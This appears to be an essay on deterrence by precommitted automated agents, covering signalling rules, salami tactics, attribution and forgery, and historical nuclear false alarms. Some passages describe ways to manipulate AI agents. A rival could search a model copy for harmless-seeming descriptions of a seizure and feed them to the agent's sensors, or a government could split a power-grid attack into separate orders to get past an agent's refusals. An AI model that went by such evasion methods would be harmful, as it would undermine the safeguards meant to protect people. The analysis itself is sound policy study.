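An example shows how much this evidence matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader would carry out a threat in person and a 95% chance that an active agent would. Because leaders dislike being bound, the rival initially sees only a 5% chance that this government has activated an agent. Governments with an active agent always announce it, and half of those without one falsely claim to have one. The announcement raises the rival's estimate that an agent is active only to 9.5%. The rival then thinks the threat is 27% likely to be carried out, not much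 more than the 20% for a leader acting in person.

Suppose the rival also runs an inspection that is right 90% of the time, and it indicates that the agent is active. Its estimate rises to 49%, and the perceived chance of retaliation to 56%. Most of the gain comes from the inspection and very little from the announcement.

A reputation for honesty can have the same effect. If the rival expected only one in twenty governments without an agent to bluff, the announcement alone would raise its estimate to 51%. But rivals would probably take an ordinary threat from such a government more seriously too, so it would need the agent less. Governments that others distrust have the most to gain from an agent, but their announcements are the least credible, so they have to rely on inspection.

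In a standoff like the game of chicken, even a believable agent changes the outcome only with some rivals. A rival that would back down at a 10% chance of retaliation would already have yielded to the human leader, while one that would back down only at 70% would yield to neither the leader nor the agent. The agent makes a difference with rivals in between, and the state often cannot tell in advance which kind of rival it faces.

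### Committing to a signal and keeping the choice to fight

Leaders of the kind Reiter describes might accept a narrower commitment. In the scheme proposed by Sawada and colleagues, a state decides in advance how it will signal its resolve, but keeps the choice between fighting and backing down. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it publishes a rule that assigns a visible, costly action to each level of resolve. When the dispute arises, the state learns its resolve and takes the action the rule requires, and the rival then decides whether to attack.

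Without such a rule, a resolved state in the province example had to send a signal costing at least 5.3, because an unresolved state would have copied a less costly one. If the rule binds, an unresolved state cannot copy the signal, so the two states' actions only have to differ enough for the rival to tell them apart. If the smallest noticeable exercise costs 1, the resolved state can hold that exercise and the unresolved one can do nothing.

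The table compares the options when the state is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved.

| How the state signals | State's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 4.8 | 40% |
| Penalty for backing down, at most 6 | 7.3 | 29% |
| Sunk cost of 5.3, no binding rule | 7.8 | 17% |
| Sunk cost of 1 under a binding rule | 10.0 | 17% |
| Penalty for backing down of at least 10.2 | 11.5 | 33% |

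A large audience cost gives the state the best result, better than a binding rule does, but it also doubles the chance of war. If the state cannot create a large enough audience cost, the binding rule gives it a better result and a lower chance of war. Sawada and colleagues prove that this holds however likely the state is to be resolved, under some technical conditions, mainly that a signal with a low enough cost is available and that the state's expected payoff rises at an increasing rate as the rival becomes more confident that the state is resolved.

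The rule can also reverse the usual meaning of a costly action. Suppose a state is 80% likely to be resolved, meaning that it would fight, and a military exercise costs 1. Holding the exercise only when resolved costs 0.8 on average, while holding it only when unresolved costs 0.2 and the rival learns just as much. The best rule therefore has the state hold the exercise only when it would not fight. An exercise would then reassure a rival that knew the rule, and the absence of one would worry it.

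No state would follow this rule voluntarily, because once it learned that it was unresolved, it could save 1 by staying quiet and gain another 5.3 on average from being mistaken for a resolved state. Sawada and colleagues suggest making the rule binding through either a law that executive agencies must carry out or an automated system that assesses the state's resolve and then takes the action itself, for example by issuing warnings or using up ammunition without hurting anyone.

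Governments already have parts of such a system. DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, links threat levels to preplanned actions that are both expensive and informative. During the Cuban missile crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his colleagues that the Soviets would notice any reduction in readiness at once and take it as a sign. He also wanted the bomber force to stand down soon because the alert was using up so many spare parts. But officials can choose the level, so DEFCON is not a binding rule of the kind Sawada and colleagues have in mind.

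Automating a signal, such as a military exercise, is much safer than automating a response, such as a launch, because an exercise ordered by mistake wastes fuel but doesn't kill people. A mistaken signal could still do serious harm. In the province example, if an agent wrongly signalled that a resolved state was unresolved, every rival would attack instead of one in three, and the state would fight them all.

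The harder problem is how the agent would learn the state's resolve. Resolve depends largely on what leaders are willing to do, and a leader who wanted to look tough could give the agent a false assessment. Sawada and colleagues leave for future research the case where a state can alter its plan or interfere with the algorithm. Public facts that leaders cannot easily fake, such as how much of the country's trade passes through the disputed area, would not solve the problem, because a rival can look them up and would learn nothing new from an agent that only repeated them. The agent would need information that it can verify and the rival cannot, such as classified war plans or secret troop deployments, and the rival would have to trust that the agent was reading the genuine documents.

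## How rivals evade or provoke a published trigger

A threat deters only a rival that knows about it, so a state that relies on a precommitted threat has to publish its trigger. The rival can then plan actions that fall just short of the trigger, and a third country that wants the two states to fight can try to set it off.

Rivals can also evade or provoke the triggers of ordinary threats, but officials can decide at the time that a near miss was close enough to punish, or that an apparent breach looks like a trick. A precommitted agent follows its policy even where the policy has gaps. Inspection makes evasion easier, because a rival that tests the agent to confirm that it would retaliate can also test thousands of hypothetical moves to find those that would not trigger retaliation.

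### Slices, seizures and near misses

A state uses salami tactics when it takes what it wants in slices, each too small to provoke the response that taking the whole would. Schelling illustrated this in *Arms and Influence* with a child whose parent has told it to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and each time the parent has to decide whether this is really different from a moment ago. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938, obtained the Sudetenland at Munich that autumn and occupied Prague the following March. Britain and France went to war only after he misjudged how much more they would accept and invaded Poland. Few territorial disputes since 1918 have followed this pattern.

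A slice usually takes the form of a fait accompli. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines this as a deliberate change to the status quo without the adversary's prior consent, which leaves the adversary to accept the change or try to reverse it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates the tactic with a robbery. A robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, or threaten him until he hands it over. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which requires no credible threat.

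Russia made this bet when it seized Crimea in 2014. The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty. It also cites Altman's count of 65 limited land grabs since 1945. Crimea was unusually large, since most such seizures involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land in long-running border disputes, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

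A precommitted threat could help against this tactic, because an agent would retaliate even when fighting over the loss was no longer worthwhile, but the rival can then look for places that the trigger does not clearly cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. An agent protecting an ally's outlying islands would need a map showing which rocks the trigger covers, and the ally and its rival may have disputed that map for decades.

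Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918, and finds that only the Falklands seizure led to war and that no third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. He warns that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea" and often prefers tripwire troops, though he adds that deploying them can itself be provocative.

Threshold gaming means acting just short of a known trigger. In September 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. Iran would cross it by amassing enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) put that amount at 240 to 250 kg. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors, Iran had by then made 324 kg of this material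 as a gas, but only 182 kg remained in that form because Iran had processed the rest.

Michael Singh of the Washington Institute pointed out that Iran could speed up or reverse the growth of its stock, and so control the pace of the confrontation. Iran also kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the three months before the May report, it installed 886 older machines at its Natanz plant and 509 of a more advanced type, though some of the 509 were empty casings and none was yet enriching uranium there. Once running, the added machines would shorten the time Iran needed to get from just below the line to enough uranium for a bomb.

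Even Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line. The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line* reports that Amos Yadlin, a former head of military intelligence, said Iran had crossed it, while Netanyahu said Iran was approaching it "systematically". If the line had covered all the uranium Iran had ever enriched to 20%, Iran would have been well over it.

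Iran had another reason to process the gas, since it said it wanted fuel for research reactors. The line may also have done some good. According to the IAEA (2014), the stock fell from 209 kg when an interim deal took effect in early 2014 to 38 kg within months.

A precise trigger also implies that actions short of it will be tolerated. The United States treated uranium enrichment above 90% as a sign that Iran was seeking a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, inferred from this that Washington would probably tolerate enrichment above Iran's level at the time, 20%, but below weapons grade.

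### Taking four units at a time

Suppose a rival gains 1 for each unit of a disputed area it takes and loses 30 if the state retaliates. The state's agent retaliates whenever the rival takes 10 or more units at once. A rival that takes 10 units in one move ends up 20 worse off. If it takes 4 units at a time, it has 20 units after five moves without triggering retaliation.

The state could have its agent keep a running total of what the rival takes and retaliate once that reaches 10 units. The third slice would then bring the total to 12 and trigger the response. Computers are well suited to keeping such a count, whereas a new government may treat whatever its predecessors tolerated as the starting point. But the rival can still take 9 units and stop. After that, a single patrol that strays over the line triggers a punishment meant for a seizure of 10. If the agent drops old slices from the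 count after a year, this danger fades, but the rival can take 9 units every year.

Alternatively, the agent could respond to a slice of x units with probability x/10, reaching certainty at 10 units. A rival that takes 4 units then loses 12 on average and gains 4. Taking 1 unit loses it 3 and gains it 1, so no slice is small enough to be worth taking. This is a version of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", with the odds published in advance.

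Accidents make the lottery dangerous. If stray patrols enter the area ten times a year, and the agent counts each as a slice of 1, the chance of at least one retaliation within the year is 65%. The state could lower the probability of retaliation to x/25, which would cut that chance to about 34%. A rival's expected loss from a slice of 4 would still slightly exceed its gain, 4.8 against 4, but a rival that valued each unit at 1.3 would start slicing.

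The agent has to make a fresh draw each time. Suppose the state instead picks one secret threshold between 1 and 10 and keeps it. A first slice of 1 unit carries a 10% risk, just as in the lottery, but if the agent doesn't retaliate, the rival knows that slices of 1 are safe. A rival that plans to take twenty such slices and stop if the agent retaliates expects to gain about 15.

The state could also make the punishment proportional to what the rival takes, for example through sanctions that impose a loss of 1.5 for each unit. Slicing then gains the rival nothing, and an accident brings only a small punishment. But the state needs punishments that come in small sizes, and a rival that values each unit at 2 will accept the loss and take the unit anyway.

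| Agent's policy | What the rival can take | Proportion | Predictability | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate for 10 units at once | Any number of slices of up to 9 | Ignores small seizures, however many | High | Low |
| Retaliate when the running total reaches 10 | 9 units in all | The last small slice brings the full punishment | High if both sides keep the same count | Rises as the total nears 10 |
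| Retaliate with probability x/10 | Nothing worthwhile | Right on average, but a slice of 1 can cost 30 | Known odds, unknown outcome | Every minor incident is a gamble |
| Retaliate for any slice | Nothing worthwhile | Very poor for small slices | High | Very high |
| Penalty of 1.5 per unit | Nothing, unless it values a unit above 1.5 | Good | High | Frequent but mild |

Of these, the proportional penalty is the easiest to accept, but it suits trade and money better than territory or nuclear weapons. Where the only available punishment is severe, any policy that stops small, successive encroachments must accept some risk of a severe response to a minor one.

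### Decision rules that allow for gaming

Computer scientists study a similar problem that arises when banks, schools or employers use an algorithm to sort people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models it as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and people then spend effort or money to change what it measures. The decision-maker therefore does better by anticipating this response when choosing the rule.

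Suppose people who score at least 60 on some measure tend to repay their loans, and anyone can easily add up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. The bank should set its cutoff at 70. Applicants with a genuine score of 60 to 69 then have to inflate their scores too, so the higher cutoff also burdens people who would probably have repaid.

A state can set its trigger in the same way. If the rival could disguise 2 of every 10 units it seized, perhaps as fishing stations, the agent should respond to 8 visible units. That would also punish a rival that openly took 8 and hid nothing. The state can instead base the trigger on something the rival cannot change without giving up what it wants. Iran could turn enriched gas into fuel and keep its centrifuges, so a limit on centrifuges would have been harder to evade than a limit on gas.

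Braverman and Garg later showed in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) that a deliberately noisy rule, which accepts people with a probability between 0 and 1, can be more efficient than any fixed cutoff. Someone just below a cutoff has a strong reason to work for a few more points. If the chance of acceptance rises gradually, a few more points help too little to justify the effort. The lottery over slices works the same way, since no size of slice is worth taking.

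They also found that such rules are unstable, because a decision-maker who has seen the application would rather decide outright than draw lots. A government is similarly tempted to decide for itself after a small seizure, and an agent it cannot override would remove that temptation.

The analogy is limited because a bank deals with thousands of applicants and can see from the results whether its rule works, while a state faces one or two rivals and may learn only by fighting that it has set the odds wrongly.

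### Precise rules and broad standards

All of these triggers are precise rules, like a speed limit. The alternative is a broad standard, like a duty to drive carefully, which leaves somebody to judge each case afterwards. In 2021, for example, the American envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort". In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) thought this was no longer good enough. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% and was probably a month or less from having enough for a bomb, so they urged Washington to decide which advances were worth threatening force to prevent.

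A vague standard gives the rival no exact line to stop behind, so a cautious rival will keep its distance. A bolder one may think the line is further away than it is and cross it. When a human government sets the standard, it can respond with a warning, but an agent that had to retaliate would start a war that neither side expected.

An agent that could interpret the purpose of a treaty might close many gaps. It could recognise that five slices of 4 amount to a seizure of 20, or that a new fishing station has a runway. But the rival also has to predict what the agent will conclude, just as the published lottery deters only because the rival knows the odds. Suppose the agent would treat a slice of 4 as a breach 40% of the time, but the rival believes the figure is 5%. The rival expects to gain 4 and lose 1.5, so it goes ahead, and the state runs the risk of conflict without having deterred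 the rival.

Jensen and colleagues' tests showed that current models would be hard to predict. A rival with a copy of the model could predict the agent better, but it could also search for descriptions of a seizure that the model classifies as harmless. It could then arrange for the agent's sensors and news sources to supply those descriptions.

A broad standard is much easier to justify when the agent's job is to refuse, since a mistaken refusal usually does little harm. A model that interprets rules by their purpose can add refusals to a hard-coded list, as long as it can never remove any. In this case, the state itself or its other agents would be looking for gaps, rather than a rival. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the exploitation of legal loopholes as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

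A government that wanted to attack a power grid through an agent designed to refuse such attacks could split the attack into separate orders, telling the agent first to map a network, then to collect passwords, then to test a software update. An agent that judged each order separately might carry out all three. To prevent this, it would need to remember earlier orders and assess them together. A model that judges the purpose of orders is a better safeguard than a list of forbidden actions, provided that it sees all the orders.

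For severe retaliation, a precise rule that the rival can read is a better trigger than the model's judgement. The state could let that judgement set off only mild, reversible penalties.

### Faked triggers and uncertain culprits

A rival may try to avoid setting off a published trigger, but someone who wants a war, or wants the state to disgrace itself, has a reason to set it off. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, then matters as much as detecting the attack. Attribution is easy and reliable for a massive nuclear strike, as Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out, but much harder for a cyberattack.

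Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analysed deterrence when a defender faces several possible attackers and sees only imperfect evidence of whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The defender wants to punish the guilty party and nobody else. It can make three kinds of mistake:

- It can raise a false alarm. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan.
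- It can miss an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.
- It can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, through which the attacks had come. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

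An agent with orders to retaliate on the first assessment in 1998 would have punished Iraq for what the teenagers did.

Some attackers deliberately cause the third mistake by making their attack look like another state's. American authorities said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to impersonate states that are already aggressive, and those whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender readily believes the evidence against them. A precommitted threat against a notorious rival is therefore among the easiest for someone else to trigger.

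Attackers also affect one another without any forgery. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. An agent that watched only the most dangerous rival would make every other attacker less likely to be blamed.

Better evidence about who attacked can make attacks more likely. Suppose investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code, the defender has more reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible, and retaliates less often. In a numerical example, this raises the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third. A defender could avoid this by committing in advance to keep responding to the ordinary evidence as before.

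Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can fix its retaliation policy in advance never faces more attacks than one who decides afterwards, and usually faces fewer. The best policy can mean retaliating less in some cases. In one example, a defender that decides afterwards retaliates half the time after either weak or strong evidence, while one that commits in advance retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. Commitment deters more attacks, so a larger share of the remaining weak signals are false alarms. The defender should direct the extra retaliation at the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

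This is the strongest theoretical support for a precommitted agent in cyber conflict, but the model assumes that punishing a known culprit is always worthwhile, so it leaves out the credibility problem that such agents are meant to solve. It also covers impersonation only in a separate version where the defender cannot commit itself, although strong evidence becomes the most useful kind to forge once an agent is certain to respond to it.

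Suppose that over some period a rival attacks ten times and others twice fake an attack by it. Strong evidence against the rival follows 90% of its real attacks and half of the fakes. An agent that retaliates on strong evidence then strikes the rival rightly nine times and wrongly once. If the threat works and the rival attacks only once, the agent strikes rightly 0.9 times on average and wrongly once, so more than half of its strikes are mistaken. The threat has still prevented nine attacks without adding any mistakes. But if the agent's reliability tempts others to fake six attacks, it makes three mistaken strikes.

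A third country has more reason to forge evidence that the trigger has been met if the agent is easier to fool than officials. Suppose the country would gain 10 from a strike on the rival and lose 1 by attempting a forgery. Officials who asked who stood to benefit might be fooled 5% of the time, so the expected gain would be 0.5, which is less than the loss. If the agent would be fooled half the time, the expected gain would be 5.

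The state could program a milder punishment for uncertain cases. Baliga and colleagues warn that a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence if the defender is tempted to use it instead of the stronger one whenever in doubt. A fixed policy would limit this temptation by specifying which evidence calls for which weapon. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they also write that a country should retaliate when it has the right information and accept that it cannot deter every cyberattack.

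Requiring several independent kinds of evidence makes forgery less attractive. Suppose a forger has a 50% chance of faking each kind, spends 1 on each, and gains 10 if it succeeds. If the agent requires three kinds, the forger spends 3 for a 12.5% chance of success, worth 1.25. The agent would still recognise 73% of real attacks if each kind appeared after 90% of them. If retaliation did 30 in damage, a rival would expect to lose about 22 by attacking, more than enough to deter an attack that would gain it 10. Three sensors that rely on the same network are not independent, because one intruder may be able to compromise them all.

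## What nuclear alarms and crises show about removing human discretion

False evidence can reach an agent even when nobody has forged it. Missile warning systems have produced false alarms for decades, and the officers who received them had only minutes to decide whether to believe them. As far as outsiders know, no state has let a machine decide by itself to launch nuclear weapons, so these alarms are the closest thing to a record of what a retaliating agent would face. They are also the usual argument for human discretion, meaning an official's freedom not to follow a warning or a plan.

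### How often the warnings were wrong

The best official count of false alarms covers the United States from January 1979 to June 1980 and comes from two senators who investigated a run of them. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars then tracked the missile. The data went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analysed them; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's main post; and its alternate. When something unusual appeared, the duty officers held a conference call.

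In those eighteen months they held 3,703 routine calls, almost seven a day, often because a satellite had picked up some other source of heat. Another 147 calls, about two a week, dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

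Two of the four alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the alarm. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers considered starting that call but did not do so at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. An agent that followed the procedure exactly would have escalated the alarm further than the officers did.

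The other case, on 15 March 1980, was a Soviet training exercise. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, once it was clear that the missiles would land in the Soviet Far East (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that all four command posts received the warning, so it did not look like a local glitch. Defence secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter, in an explanation attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars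 were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown said that no nuclear forces went on alert, whereas Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event, but he had a reason to reassure the president. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens, which complicates Brown's account. Four months later, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

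The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message showing zero incoming missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first reading, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

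Hart and Goldwater found that officers doubted the readings because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig's minute-by-minute reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), is less reassuring. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, and an airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the error, and the false readings returned. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and ended its alert 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had closed.

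These officers had better information than the faulty display, yet still gave the display a good deal of weight. A machine might have done better or worse, depending on its inputs. A 1968 history of SAC suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles, according to the National Security Archive (2019). An agent following such a doctrine would have launched on 3 June if it read SAC's display, but would have had no reason to launch if it were connected directly to the satellites and radars.

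One story from this period shows discretion nearly failing. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this story to the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour of the call. Brzezinski never doubted the warning himself. He learned it was false only because separate sensors showed no attack and Odom told him in time.

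### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was far from certain. In an interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

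Petrov's job was to report alarms to higher command centres, and he had no authority to launch anything. Popular accounts overstate his role when they say he alone prevented a nuclear war. As the section on retaliating agents explained, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation. Podvig adds that they might not have retaliated even after a single detonation, which they could have taken for an accident. Petrov's judgement stopped the process early, with several steps left before a launch. Still, in that tense autumn, a less sceptical officer could have pushed the leadership towards the preliminary command that made a launch possible.

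The alarm that seems to have reached the highest level of command involved no malfunction. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. A Russian radar detected it, and its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, Russian officers could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

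Analysts disagree about how dangerous this was. A nuclear war would be unlikely to start with a single rocket, though some planners feared that one warhead exploding high over Russia could blind its radars before a larger attack. Yeltsin also had an interest in looking firmly in charge. Under the Soviet procedure, his next step would have been the preliminary command, not a launch. Podvig thinks Russia has probably kept the basics of this procedure, although since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way.

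### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's estimate of 50/50 was probably much too high, because false alarms are far more common than nuclear attacks. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and a real attack always sets off the alarm. Over a thousand years there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

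Suppose an independent check, such as a radar that looks for what the satellite has reported, confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If there are 1,000 false alarms for each real one, ten false alarms and one real one pass the check, so an alarm that passes is real about 9% of the time. A second independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 91%.

The gain depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that also affects the check, for example because both sets of data pass through the same computer. All 100 of those alarms pass the check, along with nine of the other 900. Only 0.9% of the alarms that pass are then real. Extra checks barely help, because the alarms from the shared fault pass those too. If every false alarm came from a shared fault, the share of passing alarms that are real would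 fall back to 0.1%.

| Checks that confirm the alarm | Chance it is real, faults independent | Chance it is real, one false alarm in ten fools every check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 9% | 0.9% |
| Two | 91% | 1.0% |
| Three | 99.9% | 1.0% |

The November 1979 alarm came close to the case in the right-hand column. Four command posts agreed, but all four were showing the same simulated attack. In June 1980 the faulty chip sent different numbers to different posts, and the disagreement helped expose the fault. A fault that sent every post the same plausible number would have been harder to recognise.

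By the same figures, an agent that retaliated after one independent check would misfire about once a century, or 1% a year, which is ten times the assumed risk of attack. With two independent checks, it would misfire about once in 10,000 years, and would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk of attack by more than a tenth. With the shared fault, its misfire rate would be 10% a year however many checks the designers added. The case for the agent therefore depends almost entirely on an estimate of how often its sensors fail together, which its builders cannot measure well in advance.

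People, unlike an extra sensor, can judge how likely an attack is in the first place. Wright thinks that low tension between the superpowers made officers more sceptical in November 1979. That advantage disappears in a crisis. If leaders put the yearly chance of attack at 10% instead of 0.1%, an alarm that has passed one independent check looks 91% likely to be real, even though it might be just as false as the last one. An agent with a fixed rule would at least not lower its threshold for launching as relations worsened.

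### Cuba, when the plan was wrong

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Four days earlier, President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if this happened, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. The evidence was correct, so better sensors would not have helped. The agreed condition had been met and the response was ready, but Kennedy chose to wait.

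Kennedy did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the American aircraft without Moscow's approval, or that Soviet troops there already had warheads for short-range nuclear weapons. An agent bound to the agreed plan for a downed aircraft would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to an attack their government had not ordered. Kennedy instead settled the crisis by publicly promising not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The plan had not included these promises. Waiting did not destroy his credibility, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to remove the missiles from Cuba.

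Discretion also created some of that day's danger, since the officers who shot down the U-2 made that decision themselves. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and Khrushchev told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave that order.

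Scholars disagree about why the crisis ended peacefully. Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), gives luck much of the credit. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that both leaders were so determined to avoid war that they were never very close to it. If Mueller is right, the crisis is weaker evidence for the value of last-minute judgement, because the leaders would have found another way to stop. Even so, a precommitted agent would be worrying, because it would not have shared their determination to avoid war.

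### The mobilisation plans of 1914

In July 1914, Russia's leaders wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary, which had declared war on Serbia, without provoking Germany. But their army had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day.

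Germany's only current war plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia. On 1 August, a message from London led Wilhelm to think that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to plan and an improvised one would produce a disorganised mob. The message was based on a misunderstanding, and that night Wilhelm let the attack go ahead. After the war, Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on the army's railways, argued that the trains could have been redirected.

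A. J. P. Taylor made the strongest case for blaming the plans, arguing in *War by Timetable* (1969) that statesmen who meant only to frighten one another were trapped by their railway schedules. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991) that the leaders understood that mobilising would probably mean war. On this view, they made a political choice rather than losing control. Fritz Fischer went further and argued that Germany's leaders had been willing to provoke a great war to expand their power. The Tsar's reversal on 29 July favours Trachtenberg because it shows that a leader could still stop the process. Taylor is more convincing on the narrower claim that having only one plan removed moderate options.

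Unlike a precommitted threat, the German plan was also secret, so it could not deter anyone. A published agent might have made Austria-Hungary more cautious if its leaders had known for certain that Russia would fight. But several states' plans responded to one another, and publishing them would not have removed the danger of one plan setting off another. Journalists raised a modern version of this danger in 1980, when they asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and start a "chain reaction". An official could only say that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. If both sides had used agents, and engines starting on one side's airfields had counted towards the other's trigger, a faulty 46-cent chip might have set off both agents.

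### What the record leaves out

The list of false alarms contains only those that somebody caught, because if an officer had believed one and a war had followed, few historians might have survived to record it. The list is also short. If each of the four main alarms had carried a 40% chance of ending in a launch, the world would still have had about a one-in-eight chance of getting through all four, so its survival is weak evidence that people are reliable.

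The record also does not include a machine that faced the same alarms and got them wrong. A rule that required agreement between satellites and radars would not have triggered in 1979, 1980 or 1983. A rule that required nuclear explosions on the country's soil would not have triggered in those years or in 1995. The officers mostly checked other sensors, which is easy to automate. Petrov's observation that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles is harder to write into a rule in advance, but a designer who had thought of it could have included it.

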